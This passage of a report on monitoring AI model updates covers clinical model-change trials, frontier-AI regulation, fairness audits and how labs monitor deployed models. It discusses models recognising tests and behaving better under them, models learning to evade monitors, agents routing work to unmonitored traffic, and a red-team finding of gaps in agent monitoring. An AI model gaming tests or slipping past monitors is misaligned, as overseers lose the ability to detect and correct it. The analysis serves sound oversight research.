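AEGIS separately raises an alarm about the model in use if the drift score exceeds 0.90 or that model does badly on the new data. All the limits are illustrative. The researchers built rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the results can be used to check the logic of the rules but not to estimate how often real systems drift.

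| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original model | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Approve on condition |
| 7 | Clean, but training data mixed with the other hospital's | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted measurements | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
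| 9 | Clean | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted measurements and labels | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

AEGIS detected the severe failure in round 10. A rule based on AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, would have missed it, because AUROC had only fallen from 0.922 for the original model to 0.912.

The decisions in rounds 7 and 8 are harder to defend. AEGIS sent the round 7 model to clinicians for review but approved the round 8 model outright, even though it was slightly less sensitive. The study's comparison with simpler rules shows that without the alarm, round 8 would also have gone to review. Afdideh and colleagues present the result as a strength, since a threat to the old model is a reason to bring in the new one sooner. That is reasonable if the new model is good, but the round 8 model had just failed the same comparison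 that sent the round 7 model to review.

In round 9, the new model passed even though it raised false alarms for 14.4% of patients without sepsis, up from 6.7% for the original. Nurses would have noticed the increase, but the rules compare the new model with the original only on sensitivity. The limit for specificity was 0.60, well below the new model's 0.856.

The drift score also depends on the number of patients in a batch. It appears to be the share of 34 monitored inputs whose distribution has detectably changed (0.412 is 14 out of 34), and small changes are easier to detect in large samples. In a separate test, the researchers compared the same two hospitals using batches of different sizes. The average score was 0.15 with 100 patients, 0.40 with 500 and 0.54 with 1,000. At the limit of 0.30, AEGIS flagged none of the batches of 100 and all of the batches of 500, although the difference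 between the hospitals was the same. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches of each size from the original hospital, but the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

### Small steps and a moving reference

A second trial of AEGIS, on a model that outlines brain tumours in MR scans, used real differences between groups of patients. Here the rules compared each new model with the last released model on a fixed set of scans. The score measures how well the model's outline overlaps an expert's, and 1 is a perfect match.

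By round 7, the released model scored 0.742. The next five models scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698, and AEGIS rejected them all. Afdideh and colleagues then varied how large a drop the rules would tolerate. With a tolerance just above 0.019, AEGIS would have approved the model that scored 0.723 and made it the new reference. Each later model would then have been close enough to the one before to be approved too. The score would have fallen by 0.044 in total, and the absolute floor of 0.676 would not have prevented this.

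Comparing every update with the original, as in the sepsis trial, prevents this decline but allows later updates to lose earlier improvements. The sepsis model reached a sensitivity of 0.753 in round 5. A later version with a sensitivity of 0.709 would have passed because it was within 0.015 of the original's 0.723, even though it was 0.044 worse than the round 5 model. A maker can avoid both problems by requiring each update to pass a comparison with the original and another with the version it would replace.

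The alarm in the tumour trial was too sensitive. It went off in round 3 because the score fell from 0.748 on one batch of scans to 0.745 on the next. Afdideh and colleagues call this a correct warning of a change in the data. But scores varied so much between patients that two batches of 200 from the same population would typically differ by about 0.02 by chance. An alarm that responds to any fall will go off about half the time when nothing has changed.

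### What frontier developers must do after release

The rules for frontier models mostly use the second design, a trigger, and leave much of its definition to the developer.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. A developer that signs it must update a model's safety report when it has reason to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer and a material change in how people use the model. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

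California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it once a year and issue a report with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Each developer sets out in its own framework when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

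Developers have used similar triggers in their own policies. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full new assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or had received six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models, as well as significant changes in how an existing model is deployed if those changes meant the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied.

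Abraham and Bucknall argue that current duties attach mainly to the model itself, rather than to system prompts, filters and routing, and that laws refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without specifying what behaviour would qualify. The European Commission offers a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training. California's SB 53 fits Abraham and Bucknall's description well because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a new prompt or a weaker filter is not obviously a modification of the model. The Code of Practice and OpenAI's framework cover more changes, since removing a filter could undermine the case that the risks are acceptable, though the developer decides whether it has.

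These rules also concern very large harms. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Even if every change to prompts and routing counted as a change to the model, these rules are therefore unlikely to require much when a chatbot flatters users, publishes antisemitic posts or writes worse code for a month.

### Three triggers for hosted models

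Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace the vague wording with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

A *capability trigger* requires the provider to re-evaluate the model in full when a change moves benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly alters what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety prompts, or gives it a new dangerous ability. A *drift trigger* requires the provider to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a set amount while its name stays the same. A *component trigger* requires the provider to disclose, within a fixed time, any change it makes to a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the tools.

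The failures described earlier give some idea of how this would work.

| Case | Trigger | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophantic update | Drift, if the prompts included personal advice | New documentation, but a full evaluation only if the capability tests measured flattery |
| Grok's old instructions | Component | None at the time, because xAI did not know it had added them |
| Misrouted requests for Claude | Component, when Anthropic changed how it spread work across servers | A disclosure, which might have helped users to explain the bad answers |
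| Claude Code's shorter answers | Component | A disclosure four days or more before Anthropic found the loss of quality, if the deadline was short |

The component trigger is the most useful addition because it is simple to apply and covers changes that other rules miss. But it only requires providers to disclose a change. They have to run a full evaluation only if the system's capabilities or refusals have changed, which they can't find out without some testing. The proposal therefore works only if providers run a short set of tests after every change and use the results to decide whether a full evaluation is due.

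Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers may tune their models to the reference prompts. Suppose a model used to refuse 98% of dangerous requests. After an update, it still refuses 98% of those in the reference set, which the provider has trained it on, but only 90% of others. Neither the capability trigger nor the drift trigger would detect this change. An outside tester with 500 prompts of its own would easily detect it, but would have to send those prompts to the provider's servers. The provider could then add them to the training data, so hidden prompts become less useful as they are used. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, and accept that this would reduce the problem without removing it. They also leave open how large the permitted shifts should be, since their figures are only examples.

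### Auditing fairness before an update

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) gives a mathematical version of advance permission. For example, a bank might want to replace its credit model with another kind, and an auditor wants to know which replacements would leave the disparity between two groups unchanged. The auditor never sees the old model, only a random sample of applicants with that model's decisions and a description of the set of models from which the bank will choose. Ajarra and Basu call this set $\mathcal{F}$ the strategic class.

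They measure disparity as statistical parity, the difference between the two groups' approval rates. For a model $f$ and groups $\mathcal{X}_0$ and $\mathcal{X}_1$,

$$\mu(f)=\big|\Pr[f(x)=1\mid x\in\mathcal{X}_0]-\Pr[f(x)=1\mid x\in\mathcal{X}_1]\big|$$

The prospect class consists of the models in $\mathcal{F}$ whose disparity is within $\epsilon$ of the old model's, or of the closest value that $\mathcal{F}$ allows. These are the updates that the bank could make without changing the audited result. A weak audit has to find one of these models, and a strong audit has to find all of them and no others. Either audit may fail with probability at most $\delta$.

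Yan and Zhang's earlier approach accepted an update only if it left the decisions on the audited cases unchanged. If there are enough audited cases to reconstruct the model, this rule allows almost no change. Ajarra and Basu let individual decisions change as long as the disparity stays the same.

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains a finite number of models, written $|\mathcal{F}|$, a weak audit is always possible with a sample of the order of

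$$\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

With a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, approving a range of 1,000 possible models in advance takes data on about 86,000 applicants. A range of a million models takes about 136,000, only about 60% more. These figures are upper limits, and the number needed is probably lower. Still, measuring the disparity of one known model to the same precision takes only about 1,500 applicants, half from each group. A bank that rarely updates its model may therefore need less data to test each new model than to have a whole range approved in advance.

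For infinite classes, the sample size needed depends on how flexible the models are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which the class can produce every pattern of yes and no. Measuring fairness takes less detail, because different patterns can give the same gap between the groups' approval rates. With two applicants from one group and one from the other, there are eight patterns of decisions but only five different gaps. Approving all three gives the same gap as approving nobody, and if only one of the two applicants in the larger group gets the loan, it doesn't matter which. Ajarra and Basu's "SP dimension" counts only patterns that give different gaps. In this example it is $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$, compared with a VC dimension of 3 for straight-line rules with two inputs.

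The paper gives a proof that a weak audit is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite, and that the sample must grow in proportion to that dimension. However, one step in the proof is too general. It requires any set of cases on which the class of models can produce every pattern to include both groups, which is false for a class of models that always reject one group.

They also conclude that no finite sample is enough if the VC dimension is infinite, because a model with unlimited flexibility can match the old model's decisions for everyone in the sample and differ for everyone else. Real models have a finite number of parameters, but a large neural network could still require an impractically large sample. This obstacle applies only to approving changes in advance, since once the bank has chosen its new model, the auditor can test it on fresh applicants as usual.

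In small experiments, Ajarra and Basu audited a logistic regression on two public datasets, one on criminal defendants and one on students, with neural networks and random forests as the possible updates. They could not examine every such model, so they drew a limited number at random. With 1,000 labelled cases, their estimate of the share of models that preserved the disparity was off by at most 0.5 percentage points. Their estimate of the disparity itself was off by 2.3 points for the defendants and 0.8 points for the students, both larger than the 0.5-point margin they had set.

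A bad update can pass such an audit. If the old model approved 50 of 100 applicants in each group, a new model could approve the other 50 and leave statistical parity at zero, even though it would be lending to the wrong people. If the old model had a disparity of 20 points, the auditor would look for replacements that keep it. The sample must also come from the population that will apply in future, so the guarantee does not hold under covariate shift. Ajarra and Basu suggest language models as a future use, but the provider would first have to tell the auditor what kinds of update it is going to make.

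## What should the monitoring of frontier models take from these fields?

Hospitals and banks can eventually compare a model's predictions with what happened, but developers of frontier models seldom can. The monitoring these developers described in 2026 is mostly designed to detect particular bad events, such as a user planning a cyberattack or an AI agent exceeding its instructions. Practices from medicine, lending and recommender systems could help them notice slower changes too, though most would need adapting first.

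### Monitoring in 2026

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). For this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered practitioners' views at three workshops in spring 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six kinds.

| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example |
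|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The calibration of a hospital's sepsis model |
| Operation | Whether the service runs consistently | Requests for Claude that reached the wrong servers |
| Human factors | How people use the system and respond to it | Readers who came to agree with an X-ray tool more often |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Criminals using a coding agent to break into companies |
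| Compliance | Laws, standards and policies | A yearly bias audit of a hiring tool |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | A social media feed's effect on political attitudes |

Workshop participants complained that they had no agreed standard for what to measure, few reliable answers to compare a model's output with, and logs scattered across many machines. Companies had little incentive to report incidents, and each public incident database used its own criteria. Rao and colleagues document these obstacles but do not test which monitoring methods work. The workshops and the papers both gave relatively little attention to operational monitoring, which is probably a mistake because late data in hospitals and misrouted requests at Anthropic were among the causes of problems that were easier to trace.

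OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents changed quickly during 2026. In March, according to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. By October it had four automated layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to the cases that get through these layers. Activation probes are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model while it works, and *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* reports that OpenAI's probes check every token the model produces. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes further protections against misuse and misalignment for models in public use.

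After each response, Anthropic gives Claude a short extra instruction to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5 this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper credits the method with revealing large-scale misuse since June that other methods had not identified. However, the percentages measure agreement with another automated classifier, so they do not show how much harm both systems miss.

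Other tools try to put a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe that activity in text and another to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain, although the description may still be partly wrong. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that such tools were forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

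Lindsey expects monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning to become less effective, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But this does not show that reading models' internal activity makes people safer. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* points out that researchers can interpret a signal successfully without showing that it improves on simpler checks of behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

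### What does not carry over

A sepsis model makes one kind of prediction, which a hospital can check against whether the patient developed sepsis. A chatbot may draft letters, correct programs and comfort grieving people, and no single outcome shows whether it does all three well.

People can disagree about the standard even for a tool with one purpose. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, which US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. Using the same data, the developer replied that its scores were calibrated across groups. Language model safety often has no written standard, and Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much research assumes people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it. A provider therefore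 has to write many narrow standards, such as "urge emergency care when a user describes signs of a stroke", and monitor each one separately.

The worst harms are also too rare to monitor by counting them. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 interactions, detecting even a doubling of that rate takes hundreds of thousands of labelled interactions. Providers can instead count more common warning signs, such as attempts to work around a restriction, but nobody knows how closely these track the harm itself. Users of a hosted model often cannot see when it is updated, so only the provider can reliably compare results before and after a change, unless it publishes the date of the change and keeps the old version available.

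Test recognition has no real counterpart in the hospital and credit models. A sepsis model gives the same score for the same inputs whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it had recognised a test, but its written output did not mention one. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarises research in which models trained on text about how evaluations are designed scored as safer on benchmarks.

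This can make a repeated test misleading. Let $k$ be the share of test prompts that the model recognises, $r_T$ its failure rate on those prompts and $r_U$ its failure rate on the others. The measured failure rate is

$$k\,r_T+(1-k)\,r_U$$

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the test prompts it recognises as tests and 5% of the others. If an update raises the share it recognises from 20% to 60%, the measured failure rate falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. An auditor would report an improvement, even though the model still fails in 5% of real conversations. More realistic test prompts reduce the problem, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes changes of this kind to Petri, its automated auditing tool. But if a model gets better at recognising tests each year, the prompts have to keep getting more realistic.

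### A fixed test set at every change

The clearest example of this practice is medicine's use of predetermined change control plans. The AEGIS trials showed why each update should be compared with both the original and the version it would replace. There is fairly strong evidence that such tests catch faults caused by updates, and some of it comes from language models. Anthropic, for example, found the damage from Claude Code's shorter answers as soon as it ran a broader set of tests.

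A provider has to test everything that shapes the answers, including the system prompt, filters, tools and servers. It should run the old and new versions on the same day, so that a change in the servers is not mistaken for a change in the model. A fixed test set makes results comparable across years, but the model may learn to recognise it, and developers may tune their models to it. The provider therefore also needs hidden prompts that it replaces regularly.

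A third source of tests is recent real conversations, which the provider can replay with the new version answering. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that this measures misbehaviour more accurately. Using recent conversations also brings new uses into the test, which a fixed set cannot do. But users wrote their later messages in response to the old version, so once the new version answers differently, the rest of the recorded conversation may no longer make sense.

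### Operating signals and random review

The evidence for operating signals comes from hospitals. Kopanitsa linked missing and late data to lost calibration, and the Mayo Clinic found two disconnected algorithms by checking run counts. This evidence is promising but limited to correlations from one organisation and a few individual cases.

For a language model, the equivalent warning signs include replies that stop halfway, failed tool calls, text in the wrong language and users who ask the same question again. A provider should track these separately for each model version and type of server, because an average across platforms can hide a fault on one of them. These signals are easy to collect and available within minutes. They do little to detect fluent answers that are wrong, and some could improve if a model became sycophantic, because it would please more users.

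Random human review covers some of what the other signals miss. The case for it is mainly statistical, since a random sample can reveal harms that a filter misses. None of the older fields has shown that reviewing a general-purpose model in this way catches drift early. If reviewers read $n$ random conversations and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

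If reviewers find no harms in a random sample of 3,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about one in 1,000. A service with 10 million conversations a day could still be causing up to 10,000 harms a day, even if the reviewers recognised every harm they saw.

Reviewers will also disagree, as clinicians did when they judged ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Reviewers need narrow questions with written guidance, and they should not know which version produced an answer. A provider can sample more heavily from risky subjects such as health if it records the sampling rates and corrects for them when it estimates the overall rate.

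### Limited release and the power to stop

Social media platforms already try changes on a random share of their users, which separates an update's effect from changes in the news or the season. This strongly supports using staged release to measure an update's effect. The case for staged release as a safeguard is weaker, since OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had passed a small trial that measured the wrong thing. With language models, staged release also makes the results less likely to be distorted by the model recognizing that it is being tested, because the model is doing real work for real people.

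Rollback works less well for an agent than for a hospital model. The provider can restore the old software, but it cannot unsend an email or undo a public post. Effects on people can also last, as when X's users kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to. Participants in the NIST workshops noted that nobody can retract a model once its weights are public. An agent should therefore start with narrow permissions and be allowed to take irreversible actions only after a period of reviewed use.

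Individual cases support giving a named person the power to suspend a system. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts when nurses complained, and xAI switched Grok off on X after 16 hours. thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes an OpenAI employee who welcomed the company's decision to take down a popular internal system for more testing, although this slowed the company's own work. The evidence is weak because no study in these fields compares organisations with and without such a person, but naming someone takes little effort and delay can do a lot of harm.

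Written alarm levels make that person's decision easier. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes three for hospitals: investigate, recalibrate, and return to the previous version. People would review the clinical effect before anyone acts. The triggers for review include a fall in AUROC of more than 5% and a change in calibration slope of more than 20%.

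Kopanitsa's results show why a scale needs several measures. Between the pre-launch test and the last period, System A's slope changed by 30%, but its AUROC fell by just under 5%. System D's AUROC fell by 8%, while its slope changed by 14%. Each system would have triggered a review, but on different measures. Al-Horani and Tadesse have not tested their thresholds in a hospital, and some look doubtful. For example, they would retrain a model when the population stability index exceeds 0.2, but chance alone can push the index above that level in small samples.

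Shutting down a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use would interrupt a lot of harmless, useful work and might cut off someone in a crisis. The person in charge therefore needs less drastic options, such as restoring an old system prompt, disabling one tool or sending only health questions to the previous version. This person should not report to the team whose release is in question. They must also be reachable at weekends, because problems can come to light then (OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy on a Sunday).

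### Incident records and outside access

Shared incident records in medicine are useful but limited. Outside researchers could count early recalls of AI devices because the FDA's recall data are public, but the agency's adverse event reports contain little information about slow drift. Incident counts also don't give a rate unless somebody records how often people used the system.

AI developers have no common rules for such records. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe a voluntary procedure that OpenAI announced in September. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, while complex cases take longer. The earliest of the six disclosed incidents happened the previous October, about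 11 months before publication. The six-day target helps only after somebody has noticed a problem and recognised it as an incident.

For a language model, a useful record would include the exact version, the dates, how the problem was discovered and how many conversations the provider searched. A reader's comment in *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents for* suggests sorting incidents by frequency and severity, with a category for behaviour the company looked for and did not find. The last category lets outsiders distinguish a clean result from a subject nobody examined.

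Evidence from lending, recommender systems and now frontier models supports giving outsiders access. Relman Colfax could search for fairer versions of Upstart's model only because it had access to confidential data. But Upstart and Meta changed their systems while outsiders were studying them, so outsiders need notice of changes as well as access.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test in July and August 2026. Rein works for the independent evaluator METR and Kaufman for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had unusually deep access, including to OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*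 (Cross, 2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

Cross also gives METR's estimates of monitoring coverage. About 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used strong models through another internal route, the estimate was only 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty. If misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, a monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour in the traffic it covers would catch between 68% and 85% of the total on that route. It would catch less if agents could choose to send their traffic where it isn't monitored.

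This exercise is good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses that a company has missed, but it was a single pilot. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that outside evaluations are often one-off. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside the developer to test specific claims about its monitors, including whether they cover every internal use, whether they would detect a rogue agent and whether they can be trusted themselves. OpenAI has agreed to a pilot. Embedded evaluators could follow a system through many updates, but they would need freedom to publish their findings and income that does not depend on pleasing the company.

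### Objections

Monitoring is most expensive for long agent tasks and where people have to read the output. Automated monitoring can be cheap. Claude's self-assessment, for example, reuses computation the servers have already done for the conversation and adds only a few tokens of output. Human review costs more, but a provider can concentrate it on high-stakes uses, as US banks now concentrate validation on their most important models. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model may still be unable to afford much of it.

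The privacy objection is harder to answer, because some loss of either privacy or accuracy is unavoidable. According to work cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and the times and details in them can identify a person even after the name is removed. A provider can let software process most conversations, remove identifying details from the few that people read, and publish only totals, but each of these steps removes information that a reviewer might need. Letting users opt out respects their wishes, but those who opt out may use the system for more sensitive purposes, which would bias the sample.

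Too many alarms can make people ignore all of them. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor flags 78% of these, along with 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it flags 78 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would read about 129 flagged conversations for each real case. A second, more careful automated check can reduce the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones, about 70 real cases and 200 false ones remain, so roughly one in four is real. However, the two checks together miss about 30 of the 100 harmful conversations.

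Testing every change could also delay urgent repairs. A provider that learns its model is giving out dangerous instructions should not wait for a three-day trial. It is best to agree in advance on a short list of emergency measures, such as returning to a tested version or disabling a tool, and to run the full tests after using them. Vadlamani and colleagues note that models in use have to be corrected faster than full retraining allows. Many emergency repairs will therefore be new instructions or filters, and new instructions can themselves do serious damage, as they did with Grok.

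Finally, developers may tune their models to the monitor. If they train a model until the alarms stop, they may get a model that behaves well, or one that misbehaves in ways the monitor cannot detect. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarises evidence that models can learn to evade monitors from training data that describes those monitors. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping at least one monitor's results out of training and letting outsiders hold some of the tests. It may also have to keep some details of its monitoring secret, which limits what the public can check.

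Self-assessment carries a related risk even if nobody trains against it. An update that makes Claude more willing to help with harmful requests might also make it less likely to report them as harmful. Harm would then rise while the number of flags fell. Having a fixed older model grade a sample of the same conversations would help reveal such a change.

### One update, from plan to public record

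Suppose a provider wants its assistant to stop refusing harmless questions about health. The figures in this example are invented. The provider first writes a change record that names the new model snapshot and system prompt. Needless refusals should fall from 12% to below 5%. The share of emergencies in which the assistant urges the user to get help may fall by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The head of user safety, who does not work for the product team, can stop the release at any time.

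The old and new versions then answer the same 1,000 test questions about emergencies. The old version alone is right on $b=12$ of them and the new version alone on $c=10$, so the score falls by 0.2 points. For $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}=\frac{\sqrt{22}}{1000}\approx 0.47\text{ points}$$

The true fall is therefore unlikely to exceed 1.1 points, which is within the limit. Needless refusals drop to 4%. The provider also replays 5,000 recent conversations and finds no problem, but only about 40 of them mention urgent symptoms, too few to show much.

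The service handles 20 million conversations a day. The provider gives the new version to a random 1% of users and compares them with another random 1% who keep the old version. After three days, the operating signals look normal and users rate the new version slightly higher. A filter finds about 4,800 conversations that mention urgent symptoms in each group. Reviewers read a random 1,500 from each group without knowing which version wrote the answers. At three minutes per conversation, this takes 20 people about a working day.

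The old version failed to recommend urgent care in 18 conversations (1.2%) and the new version in 45 (3.0%). The difference is 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1 point. Under the rules in the change record, any increase that chance is unlikely to explain raises an alarm. The head of user safety returns everyone to the old version that evening, before anyone knows the cause. The trial led to about 86 extra failures, compared with the roughly 8,600 expected if everyone had received the update for the same three days.

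Reviewers could find this fault because it affected a few percent of a group that the provider already knew to be at risk. If the update had harmed the user in one of every 100,000 conversations on unrelated subjects, the trial group would have contained about six cases, and the reviewers would probably have seen none of them.

The engineers find that almost every emergency in the test set appeared in the opening message, while real users often mentioned a symptom late in a conversation about something else. They retrain the model and write 1,000 longer test conversations. They add half to the permanent test set, and an outside evaluator keeps the other half hidden from the developers. The revised version passes both halves. In a second trial it fails in 17 of 1,500 conversations, compared with 18 for the old version.

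This result is still consistent with an increase of up to 0.7 points, which would mean about 1,100 extra failures a day across the whole service. The provider therefore expands the release to 10% of users and reviews four times as many conversations, which halves the margin of error. It finds no increase and releases the update to everyone except a small comparison group, which keeps the old version for another month.

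The provider publishes its first public record within six business days of the alarm. The record includes both version names, the dates, the share of users affected, the reviewers' counts and an estimate of between 40 and 140 extra failures. In it, the provider also explains which kind of conversation the tests had left out and states that the outside evaluator has checked the figures. The provider keeps the hidden prompts private. When the revised version reaches all users, the provider adds the results of the second trial, so that a customer who noticed different answers that month can see which version produced them.
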